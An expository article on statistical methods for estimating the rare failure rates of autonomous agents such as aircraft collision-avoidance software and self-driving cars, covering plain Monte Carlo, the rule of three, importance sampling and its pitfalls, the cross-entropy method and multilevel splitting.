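# Rare-event simulation and adaptive stress testing: finding and estimating the rare failures of autonomous agents

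## What is an agent's failure rate, and why can ordinary testing not measure a small one?

Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events that happen too rarely to count directly. Researchers use it on autonomous agents, which observe their surroundings and act without a person approving each step. Examples include self-driving cars, walking robots, and language models that work through tasks on a computer. Adaptive stress testing is a related technique that searches a simulator for the most likely way an agent could fail. Both exist because a well-built agent fails so rarely that ordinary testing, which means running the agent many times and counting failures, may find none.

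Much of the early work came from aviation. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the current rate of mid-air collisions among jet transports at roughly one per 650 million flight hours. They count collision avoidance software among the first uses of adaptive stress testing, which researchers have since applied to driving systems and language models.

### The parts of a test

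The collision avoidance system ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks possible, tells the pilot to climb or descend. In a test of ACAS X, the software is the *agent under test*, the system whose failures the tester is looking for. Testers usually treat the agent as a black box, which means they feed it observations and record what it does without looking inside. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system cannot fail under stated assumptions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that such proofs have to cover every possible course of events, which makes them hard to carry out for large systems, including large neural networks.

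A *simulator* is a program that computes what happens next in the agent's world. A *run* is one episode, from a starting condition to an end. A *disturbance* is anything random in a run that the simulator can vary, such as sensor noise, another pilot's turn, or the starting positions. Disturbances can occur at every time step, so the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length.

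Some disturbances are far more common than others, so testers use an *operating distribution*, which gives the assumed probabilities of the conditions the agent will meet in use. For ACAS X, engineers built one by fitting a statistical model to the close encounters in nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of the model draws a starting situation for two aircraft, and another moves them forward step by step. For cars, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, trained models to imitate the human drivers in recorded highway traffic. They concede that a failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate the operating distribution.

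A *failure predicate* is a yes-or-no rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether each run counts as a failure. A common one in aviation is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same moment. Anyone who applies this rule to a run will reach the same verdict, and a single recorded run is enough to show a failure. But the rule is only a proxy for actual collisions. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision.

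A yes-or-no rule treats two aircraft that missed each other by 600 feet the same as two that missed by six miles. A *danger score* distinguishes them by measuring how close a run came to failure. A common choice is the smallest distance between the two aircraft. O'Kelly and colleagues use the shortest time to collision at any point in the run, and count the run as dangerous when that time is at or below a chosen threshold. Simple counting does not use the score, but many of the methods that search for failures depend on it.

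### The failure rate

With these parts in place the definition is short. Write x for all the disturbances in a run, and let the failure indicator I(x) equal 1 if the run satisfies the failure predicate and 0 if it does not. The *failure rate* p is the expected value of the indicator when x comes from the operating distribution:

p = E[I(x)]

The expected value of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so p is the probability that a run drawn from the operating distribution is a failure. It depends on the agent, the distribution and the predicate. For example, the same car has a different p in snow, and its p also changes if scraping a kerb counts as a failure.

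Testers cannot always control all the randomness in a run. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore split it into a starting condition X, which the tester can choose, and a remainder Z, which the tester can neither set nor see. Their failure rate averages over both. Because Z can vary between runs, a given starting condition may have a chance of failure between 0 and 1, so an agent that succeeds once may fail on a later run from the same start.

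O'Kelly and colleagues give two reasons for measuring an agent's failure rate rather than requiring that it never fail. They argue that no driving policy can be safe in every situation, because other drivers can always crash into the car. They also doubt that anyone can write down what "correct" driving is. For example, a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it breaks a rule but may well be doing the right thing.

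### What it costs to count

The obvious way to measure p is to draw N independent runs from the operating distribution and report k/N, where k is the number of runs that fail. This method, called *plain Monte Carlo*, needs no danger score. Its estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals p on average, but it is noisy.

Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, and a variable like that has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the standard deviation of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rare event this distance matters only in proportion to p. Someone who reports zero for a rate of one in a million is off by a mere one in a million, and has learned nothing. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

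relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np))

When p is small, 1 − p is practically 1. Setting the relative error to a target e and solving for N gives

N ≈ 1/(p e²)

Np is the expected number of failures, so by the formula a test must produce about 1/e² failures. A 10% error takes 100 failures for any agent, but the number of runs needed to see them depends on the failure rate: 100,000 runs at a rate of one in a thousand, and 100 million at one in a million. Even with that many runs, the estimate will miss by more than 10% about one time in three, and getting within 10% nineteen times out of twenty takes nearly four times as many. Katz and colleagues remark that a near-collision probability of one in a billion requires billions of simulated encounters, and by the formula a 10% error would take 100 billion.

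A toy example shows the same thing more simply. Suppose each run contains one disturbance X, drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the agent fails whenever X exceeds 4. X can also serve as the danger score, with higher values more dangerous. The failure rate p can be calculated directly from the normal distribution and is 0.0000317, or 3.17 failures per 100,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate p with a 10% relative error. A tester who stops after 10,000 runs has a 73% chance of seeing no failures. In nearly nine in ten failures, X is just above the threshold, between 4 and 4.5.

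### When nothing has gone wrong

A tester with no failures in hand gets an estimate of zero, which is hardly believable, and the error formula is no help because it needs p. What the tester can still do is ask which values of p would make such a clean record surprising. If the failure rate is p, the chance of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Set that chance to 5%:

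(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/N. A failure rate above 3/N would have produced at least one failure in N runs with a probability of more than 95%. After N runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/N, a result known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations with no complications.

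The exact calculation is worth the small effort because it requires far fewer runs than a more general bound. For the same situation, Corso and colleagues give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any bounded quantity and so doesn't use the fact that the count was zero. Showing at 95% confidence that p is below one in a million takes about 1.8 trillion clean runs with that bound, compared with three million under the rule of three.

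Three million runs may still be too many to carry out. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand without falling, and the middle one of the five agents they tested fell once in 110,000 runs. A random tester would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, which is more than the robot's entire training had used. The first fall would take 77 hours to appear on average, in a simulator they describe as needing relatively little computation. They also compared 50 versions of the robot from different stages of training. By the end of the plain Monte Carlo evaluation, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the results could not be used to tell those 36 apart.

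### One crash in 100 million miles

Driving requires even more testing. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that considers one at-fault accident worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless operation, so its car is worth deploying only if p is below one in 100 million per mile. They estimate that testing this would take at least 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take 300 million miles without a crash; 100 million would give only 63%. Measuring a rate that small to within 10% would take ten billion miles.

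Kalra and Paddock did this arithmetic with real accident figures in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, and their result became a standard argument for simulation. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% at the same confidence requires about 96 deaths and therefore 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

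Those distances no longer seem out of reach. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026. But it drove them largely as a working service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release. The mileage is also much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. At the 2013 national rates, 270 million miles of driving would result in about 208 reported injuries and three deaths. A large drop from 208 injuries would be easy to detect, but with only three deaths expected, even 270 million miles without one would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

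One fair objection to the RAND calculation is that it ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to people's earlier confidence. That seems right, though the conclusion then depends on whatever justified that confidence. The same contributor defends the simple arithmetic as a check on optimism, because many safety claims fail even under its ideal assumptions that nothing about the car or the roads changes and that every mile counts as evidence.

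### Three tasks that people confuse

A simulator removes the danger of testing and some of the expense, but 100 billion runs is still a lot of computing, so researchers have looked for ways to make failures occur more often. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that researchers pursue.

*Falsification* means finding any failure at all. General-purpose optimisers, path-planning algorithms and reinforcement learning (training a program by reward, here to make the agent fail) can all do this. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failure with the highest probability under the operating distribution. The same methods can find it if their objective rewards likely disturbances, as it does in adaptive stress testing. *Failure probability estimation* estimates p itself. Plain Monte Carlo works when failures are common enough. When they are not, the main tool is importance sampling,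 which draws dangerous runs more often and corrects for the oversampling.

The three problems have different answers in the toy example. X = 7 solves the falsification problem, although values near 7 are about 15 million times less likely than values near 4. The most likely failure is just above the threshold of 4. Neither answer gives the failure rate p. If the agent also failed whenever X fell below −4, the most likely failure would be exactly as likely as before, but p would double.

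A search for failures favors dangerous runs, so the fraction of its runs that fail does not estimate p. Finding a failure quickly is therefore little evidence of how safe an agent is. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. An estimate of p must account for every region where a substantial share of the failures occur.

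*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for focusing on estimation, because a method that maps out the failures to estimate p also finds individual failures and can pick out the likeliest. In the toy example, a tester with 100 failures from plain Monte Carlo could take the one with the lowest X as the likeliest, and its value would typically be within a few thousandths of 4. Collecting those 100 failures takes 3.2 million runs, however, while an engineer who only wants a bug to fix can stop at the first failure.

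## How does importance sampling measure a small probability with few runs?

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to make up for the oversampling. Similarly, a pollster who wants to know what a town's few farmers think can interview ten times as many of them as a random sample would include, and count each farmer's answer as a tenth. The town-wide average still comes out right, and the farmers' part of it is much less noisy.

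### The estimator

The altered distribution is the *proposal distribution*. Write f(x) for the probability of a run x under the operating distribution and q(x) for its probability under the proposal. (For continuous disturbances such as sensor noise these are probability densities, but the argument is the same.) The *importance weight* of the run is

w(x) = f(x) / q(x)

so a run that the proposal makes a thousand times more likely has a weight of one thousandth. The tester draws N runs from the proposal and averages the weight times the failure indicator:

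p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

Runs without a failure contribute nothing, and each failure contributes its weight. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, proves in two lines that the estimate is unbiased. Writing E_q for an average over runs from the proposal,

E_q[w(x) I(x)] = ∫ q(x) · (f(x)/q(x)) · I(x) dx

= ∫ f(x) I(x) dx = p

Because the proposal cancels out, the tester can choose almost any proposal, as long as q(x) is above zero for every failure that the operating distribution can produce. This requirement is called the *support condition*. Weighting cannot correct for a failure that the proposal can never generate. The tester also has to calculate f(x) for each failing run, so the operating distribution must be available as a formula and not only as recordings, but the tester doesn't need to know how the agent works internally.

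### The best possible proposal

The estimate would have no variance at all if every run from the proposal gave the same value of w(x)I(x). Since the average of those values is p, the common value would have to be p. Setting f(x)I(x)/q(x) = p and solving for q gives

q*(x) = f(x) I(x) / p

This is the operating distribution with the safe runs removed and the probabilities of the failures scaled up by 1/p so that they add up to 1. Every run drawn from it would be a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single run would be enough to determine p. However, this proposal, which Owen calls perfect but unattainable, requires knowing p, the number the tester is trying to find, and I(x), which for a black-box agent nobody knows until the run is over.

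It is still useful as a target. A good proposal makes failures frequent and keeps them in the same proportions as in real operation, so if one kind of failure is twice as common as another in use, it is also about twice as common in the test.

### From 3.2 million runs to 450

In the toy example, the agent fails when a standard normal disturbance X exceeds 4. The failure rate is 0.0000317, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs for a 10% error. Suppose the tester instead draws X from a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. Half the runs now fail. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives

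w(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

so a failure right at the threshold has a weight of 0.000335, and one at X = 5 has a weight of 0.000006.

The variance of one run's contribution is E_q[w²I] − p². Here f(x)²/q(x) equals e¹⁶ times a normal curve with mean −4, and the failures begin 8 standard deviations above that mean. So E_q[w²I] is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is e¹⁶ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 8. Dividing the variance by p² gives a relative variance of about 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 per run, compared with about 31,600 for plain Monte Carlo. The relative error after N runs is √(4.5/N), so reaching a 10% error takes about 450 runs.

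A proposal that produces even more failures can give a less accurate estimate. A normal distribution with mean 8 makes 99.997% of runs fail, but it needs 1.1 million runs for a 10% error because it hardly ever produces an X between 4 and 4.5, where most of the real failures are. A test of 450 runs has a 91% chance of containing none from that interval, and its estimate is then usually too low by a factor of ten or more.

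Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, who estimate how often language models produce rare outputs, separate the two things that can go wrong. Let r be the probability that a run from the proposal fails, and let χ² measure how uneven the failing runs' weights are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Then

Var(p̂) = (p²/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

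The term (1 − r)/r, called *event scarcity*, is large when the proposal produces few failures. The other term, *weight dispersion*, is large when the proposal produces failures in the wrong proportions. Both are zero for the ideal proposal. The table gives the two terms for four ways of drawing X.

| Distribution of X | Runs that fail | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
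| Normal, mean 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 31,600 | 0 | 3.2 million |
| Normal, mean 4 | 50% | 1 | 3.5 | 450 |
| Normal, mean 8 | 99.997% | almost 0 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 4 plus an exponential variable with mean ¼ | 100% | 0 | 0.01 | about 1 |

The proposal in the last row starts at the threshold and tails off at nearly the same rate as the real failures, so its weights are almost equal. To build it, the tester has to know where the failures begin, although small errors about this do little harm. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information*, studied normal disturbances and a single convex failure region, meaning one without dents or gaps. They proved that if the proposal's mean is d standard deviations from the most likely failure, their upper limit on E_q[w²I] grows by a factor of e^(d²). This factor is 2.7 when d is 1 and about 8,100 when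 d is 3.

### An estimate that is unbiased and almost always too low

If the agent also fails when X is below −4, the true failure rate doubles to 0.0000633. The normal proposal with mean 4 still satisfies the support condition, because a bell curve never reaches zero, but it produces a value below −4 with a probability of only about 6 in 10¹⁶. A tester who draws 450 runs will see about 225 failures, all with X above 4, and will report a rate of 0.0000317 with a standard error of 10%, which is ten standard errors below the true rate.

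The estimate is still unbiased. If a run landed below −4, its weight would be at least e²⁴, or about 26 billion, and the average over 450 runs would give a "probability" of at least 59 million. This would happen in about one test in 3.6 trillion. Across all possible tests, these rare overestimates exactly balance the trillions of tests that give half the true rate, but nobody will ever run enough tests for that average to matter. Repeating the test with the same proposal won't reveal the error, because the repeats will give similar estimates.

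With this proposal, the true relative variance is now about 10¹⁵, tens of billions of times higher than with plain Monte Carlo. Plain Monte Carlo would need only 1.6 million runs for a 10% error, and about half of the failures it found would be below −4.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. Their agent fails when X is above a threshold γ or below −kγ, for some k between 0 and 3, and their proposal is a normal distribution with mean γ. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially, while the variance calculated from the runs stays modest. The estimate therefore appears precise but includes only the failures above γ, which may be the smaller share. If the lower failures in the toy example began at −3 instead of −4, the true rate would be 44 times the reported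 one.

Glasserman and Wang (1997) documented this danger in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*. They collected cases in which a proposal built by the standard theory did worse than plain Monte Carlo as failures became rarer, or had infinite variance. In all their examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way. The problem is worse for black-box agents, because nobody can work out from the design all the ways they can fail. Proposals learned from earlier runs are vulnerable too. In one of Owen's examples, a popular learning method is used to estimate the chance that the larger of two normal variables exceeds 6. It shifts its proposal towards large values of only one variable, so its estimate is about half the right answer.

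### Why the usual checks don't catch it

The standard check on importance sampling is the *effective sample size*:

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_e, equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as one weight comes to dominate. The idea is that an average with very unequal weights is about as noisy as a plain average over n_e runs.

This check catches some bad proposals. Owen estimates how likely a software project with ten tasks of random length is to take more than 70 days, when the average is about 18. He first made every task four times as long on average. In 10,000 runs the effective sample size was only 4.9, and one run carried 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, this gave an effective sample size of 7,470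 and a probability of 0.000032 with an error of about 1%. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 1,200 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

But the tester computes n_e from the weights of the runs that happened. In the toy example with failures on both sides, the 225 or so observed failures have an effective sample size of about 80, which seems large enough. The tester would get the same number if there were no failures below −4, because the runs would be the same. Including the weights of the safe runs does not solve the problem, because the effective sample size then drops to a handful whether the estimate is excellent or wrong by half. Yang and colleagues point out that, in general, unobserved failures can make the true weight dispersion arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high.

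The estimated variance has the same weakness. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) studied the common practice of stopping once the variance calculated from the runs falls below some tolerance. They proved that this will very probably happen within a number of runs that depends only on the tolerance. Some problems need far more runs than others, so a rule that stops by the same point on all of them cannot be a reliable test. This limit is about 10³⁰³ runs for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters more in principle than in practice. But they also show the check failing on an ordinary coin-tossing problem with a known answer.

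They suggest looking instead at the largest weight's average share of the total, but also give a counterexample. In a very long list of items, one item holds just over half of the total probability and the others share the rest equally. If the proposal distribution picks items uniformly, every weight is exactly ½ until the heavy item is picked. Until then, no single weight dominates, yet the estimate of the total probability is ½ when it should be 1.

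The true variance would not be a good guide either, even if a tester could know it. If the lower failures in the toy example are moved from −4 to −5, they make up less than 1% of the failure rate, so missing them hardly matters. With 450 runs, the estimate is then good almost every time, yet the true relative variance is still about 10¹⁵. The important quantity is the share of the failure rate in the regions that the proposal misses, and the observed weights contain no information about it.

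### Weights over many time steps

A driving simulator draws new disturbances at every time step, and the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

Small mismatches therefore compound. Suppose that, besides X, each run of the toy example contains 100 standard normal disturbances that don't affect whether the agent fails, and that the proposal shifts the mean of each by 0.2. Each shift raises the average squared weight by only 4%, but together they multiply it by e⁴, or about 55, so the test needs 30,000 runs instead of 450. With 400 irrelevant disturbances, it needs about five billion runs, over a thousand times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

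A long run doesn't by itself make the estimate worse. If the agent fails because many small disturbances add up, a proposal can shift all of them a little in the dangerous direction, and the weight will depend only on their sum. The estimate gets worse when the proposal shifts things that don't matter, or shifts the right things at the wrong moments. Owen's first attempt at the software project had this problem because he lengthened all ten tasks when only four were critical.

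Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the number of runs needed is roughly e^D, as long as the logarithms of the failures' weights cluster around their average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln(q*(x)/q(x)) over real failures, which measures how far the proposal q is from the ideal proposal q*. D is a sum over time steps, so if each step adds a fixed amount of mismatch, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of each run.

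A proposal for long runs therefore has to adjust its disturbances as the situation develops. A gust of wind may be dangerous just before an aircraft lands but irrelevant a minute earlier. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* takes this approach, on the grounds that earlier importance sampling methods do not scale to long runs with many variables. Yang and colleagues face the same difficulty with language models, which choose each word based on all the words before it.

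### Attempts at a guarantee

If the tester knows all the failure regions, they can use a mixture of distributions that covers each one. In the toy example, a proposal that draws X half the time from a normal distribution with mean 4 and half the time from one with mean −4 again needs 450 runs. Owen mentions a study of electrical grids with about 5,000 ways to fail "that we know of," where a mixture can have one component for each known way.

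Arief and colleagues tried to remove that qualification with a method called Deep-PrAE. It gives up on estimating p itself and estimates an upper bound, in two stages:

1. The tester collects runs by any search method, labels each as safe or failed, and trains a neural network to separate the two. The tester then adjusts the network's cut-off until it treats as safe only those conditions that the safe runs prove to be safe. Everything else counts as a possible failure.
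2. An optimiser finds the most likely point in each part of this enlarged failure region. The proposal is a mixture with one component for each of these points, and importance sampling then estimates the probability of the enlarged region.

The enlarged region contains all the real failures, so its probability is at least p. The number of runs needed in the second stage grows only as a power of ln(1/p), whereas plain Monte Carlo needs a number proportional to 1/p.

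The proof that a condition is safe assumes *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a combination of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme still causes a failure. So if a run was safe, all milder combinations of disturbances are safe too. The assumption is plausible when the disturbance is how hard the car ahead brakes, but less plausible when it is how fast a pedestrian crosses the road, because a car may hit a pedestrian who walks but miss one who runs. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, describes the assumption as a first step and notes that the search for the most likely points also assumes normally distributed disturbances.

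The bound also becomes looser as the number of disturbances grows, because the safe runs rule out less of the space. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) adds that upper bounds are of little use for comparing two prototypes with similar failure rates. Its alternative, Deep Importance Sampling, uses the network's best estimate of the failure region instead of the enlarged region. In one comparison it needed 43 times fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo for a 10% error, and on a traffic-sign classifier it needed more than 600 times fewer. But using the best estimate gives up the guarantee. If the network has missed a failure region, the estimated failure probability can again be too low without any sign of it.

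A different kind of guarantee does not depend on the shape of the failure region. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, test whether a controller succeeds from every starting condition in a set that a simplified model has marked as safe. They use a *defensive mixture*, which draws a share α of the runs from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the operating distribution. Then q(x) is never less than (1 − α)f(x), so no weight can exceed

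W = 1/(1 − α)

In the toy example with α = ½, a run below −4 would have a weight of about 2 instead of 26 billion. With the weights under control, Dietrich and colleagues can prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the observed values of w(x)I(x). The bound holds for any number of runs and remains true even if the distribution aimed at failures is badly wrong.

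They tested it on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a band of heights. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38% using importance sampling and 1.43% using a standard bound from plain Monte Carlo. The true rate was about 1.37%. On a cruise-control problem with a failure rate of about 0.8%, the importance sampling bound approached the true value faster than the standard one. Neither failure is rare by the standards of this field.

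For much rarer failures, the last term of the formula limits how small the upper bound can be. At 95% confidence that term is at least 8.6/N, however good the proposal is, so showing that p is below one in a million takes at least 8.6 million runs. The rule of three needs three million runs without a failure to show the same thing. In the toy example with α = ½, 450 runs would give an upper bound of about 3.8%, which is correct but about 600 times the true rate.

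A sharper formula could shrink the constant but not remove the dependence on 1/p. A proposal that makes some conditions more likely must make others less likely, so for any proposal there is some region with operating probability p that it samples no more often than plain Monte Carlo does. If the agent could fail anywhere, it could fail in that region, and ruling that out with 95% confidence takes about 3/p runs. A guarantee from fewer runs requires an assumption about where failures can occur, such as the monotonicity assumption in Deep-PrAE.

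## How can a search work towards failures that almost never occur?

To build a good proposal distribution, the tester has to know roughly where the failures are, but ordinary sampling hardly ever finds any. Two classical methods use the danger score to search for failures in stages. They start with runs that are worse than most, which are easy to collect, and use those to find worse ones until some of the runs are failures. The *cross-entropy method* learns a proposal distribution as it goes. *Multilevel splitting* restarts from the most dangerous runs found so far and doesn't use a proposal distribution.

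### The cross-entropy method

The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which at the start is the operating distribution.
2. Set a temporary threshold that the most dangerous tenth of the runs exceed. If more than a tenth of them already fail, use the real failure threshold.
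3. Compute the importance weight of each run past the threshold.
4. Refit the proposal to those weighted runs.

The refit makes the proposal as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the operating distribution restricted to runs past the temporary threshold. Writing θ for the adjustable parameters and Iᵢ for an indicator that is 1 when run i is past the threshold, this means choosing θ to maximise

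Σ wᵢ Iᵢ ln q(xᵢ; θ)

For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the answer is simply the weighted average of the dangerous runs:

new centre = Σ wᵢ Iᵢ xᵢ / Σ wᵢ Iᵢ

In the toy example, where the agent fails when a standard normal X exceeds 4, three rounds are enough. The table gives the values for very large batches.

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Most dangerous tenth begins at | Threshold used | New centre |
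|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4 | 4.23 |

The first batch may contain no failures, but by the third round a quarter of the runs fail. The final proposal needs about 450 runs for a 10% error, the same number as the hand-picked proposal with mean 4. If each round uses 1,000 runs, the search and the estimate together take about 3,450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

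The weights in step 3 keep the proposal near the most likely failures. Without them, the centre would pass 5 in the fourth round and keep rising, because each round's failing runs are, on average, above that round's centre.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, point out that the method is wasteful because it learns only from the most dangerous runs. An improved version replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so runs just short of the threshold still get some weight. The curve gets steeper each round until it is practically a yes-or-no rule.

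### Five hundred disturbances on Interstate 80

Researchers had already tried the cross-entropy method on simple lane-changing and car-following problems. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied it to complete driving systems. They simulated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with the car under test and five others. They tested one system that relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and another that drove using rendered camera images.

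The other drivers were modelled with *generative adversarial imitation learning*. One neural network drives, a second is trained to distinguish its driving from recordings of real traffic, and the first is rewarded when the second classifies its driving as real. The team trained several such drivers and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the last layer of their networks, so that each run could draw a new driving style. Together, these numbers and the starting positions, angles and speeds made up around 500 disturbances. Fitting the distribution does not establish how well the driving styles represent real traffic.

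The shortest time to collision guided the search on the lidar system, which ran for 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each. In the reported results, the search learned from the most dangerous 1% of runs in each round. It found that boxing the car in and speeding up the vehicles behind it by 20% made accidents more likely.

The learned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo. The benefit depended on how rare the event was. The table shows estimates for the lidar system, in dangerous runs per million, with their standard errors.

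| Time to collision at or below | Plain Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs | Plain Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

About one run in 540 reaches 0.20 seconds, and at that level the cross-entropy method was no more precise than plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. At 0.14 and 0.15 seconds, its variance was lower than plain Monte Carlo's by factors of about 2.5 and 4.4, respectively. Its estimate at 0.19 seconds is about two and a half standard errors below the result of the large reference test. This could be chance, or it could be because importance sampling is prone to underestimating without any visible sign.

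This comparison also leaves out the half a million runs used in the search. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at 0.14 seconds, half that of the cross-entropy method. The method did better on the camera system, where the search took only 20,000 runs and another 50,000 gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 per million at a threshold of 0.22 seconds. At that failure rate, 70,000 plain runs would have given a standard error of about 29 per million.

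These gains are much smaller than in the toy example, where the right proposal cut the number of runs by a factor of 7,000. One reason is that the team let the search shift the average of each of the 404 network numbers by at most 0.01. They set this limit partly to keep the drivers human-like and partly because importance weights become numerically unstable with so many disturbances. Even with a tenfold increase, only about one run in 8,000 comes within 0.14 seconds of a collision, so the test still produces few of the events it is meant to measure.

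### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids importance weights altogether. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described an early form in 1951 for estimating how many particles get through a shield. Engineers who study the reliability of structures know a version of it as *subset simulation*. The tester sets a series of increasingly dangerous thresholds and calls the set of runs past each one F₁, F₂ and so on up to the failures F. Every run in one set also belongs to all the earlier ones, so the failure rate is a product:

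p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_{L−1})

Each factor is the share of runs past one threshold that also get past the next. None of the factors is small, so a modest number of runs can measure each of them. In the toy example, the tester keeps the top tenth at each level until the threshold reaches 4:

| Level | Threshold | Share of runs that pass | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
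| 2 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.0000317 |

The difficult part is refilling the batch. After the second level, for instance, the tester has a few runs with X above 2.33 and needs many more, in the same proportions as the operating distribution would produce them. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* does this by making small random changes to the surviving runs. In the toy example, the tester can replace X with

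X′ = 0.8X + 0.6Z

where Z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, this change turns one standard normal variable into another. If X′ is above 2.33, the tester keeps it. Otherwise the old run counts again. A run at 2.5 has a 29% chance of producing an acceptable new one, and after enough changes the batch no longer depends much on which runs it started from.

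If the runs at each level were independent, a level with N runs and a pass rate of p_k would add (1 − p_k)/(N p_k) to the relative variance of the estimate. A pass rate of one tenth adds 9/N, and the five levels in the toy example add up to about 38/N. Reaching a 10% error therefore takes about 3,800 runs per level, or 19,000 in all. Real batches need more because their runs resemble each other. This method needs more runs than importance sampling with a good proposal, but the number of runs grows very slowly as failures become rarer. A failure rate of one in a billion takes nine levels and about 73,000 runs by the same formula, while plain Monte Carlo needs 100 billion.

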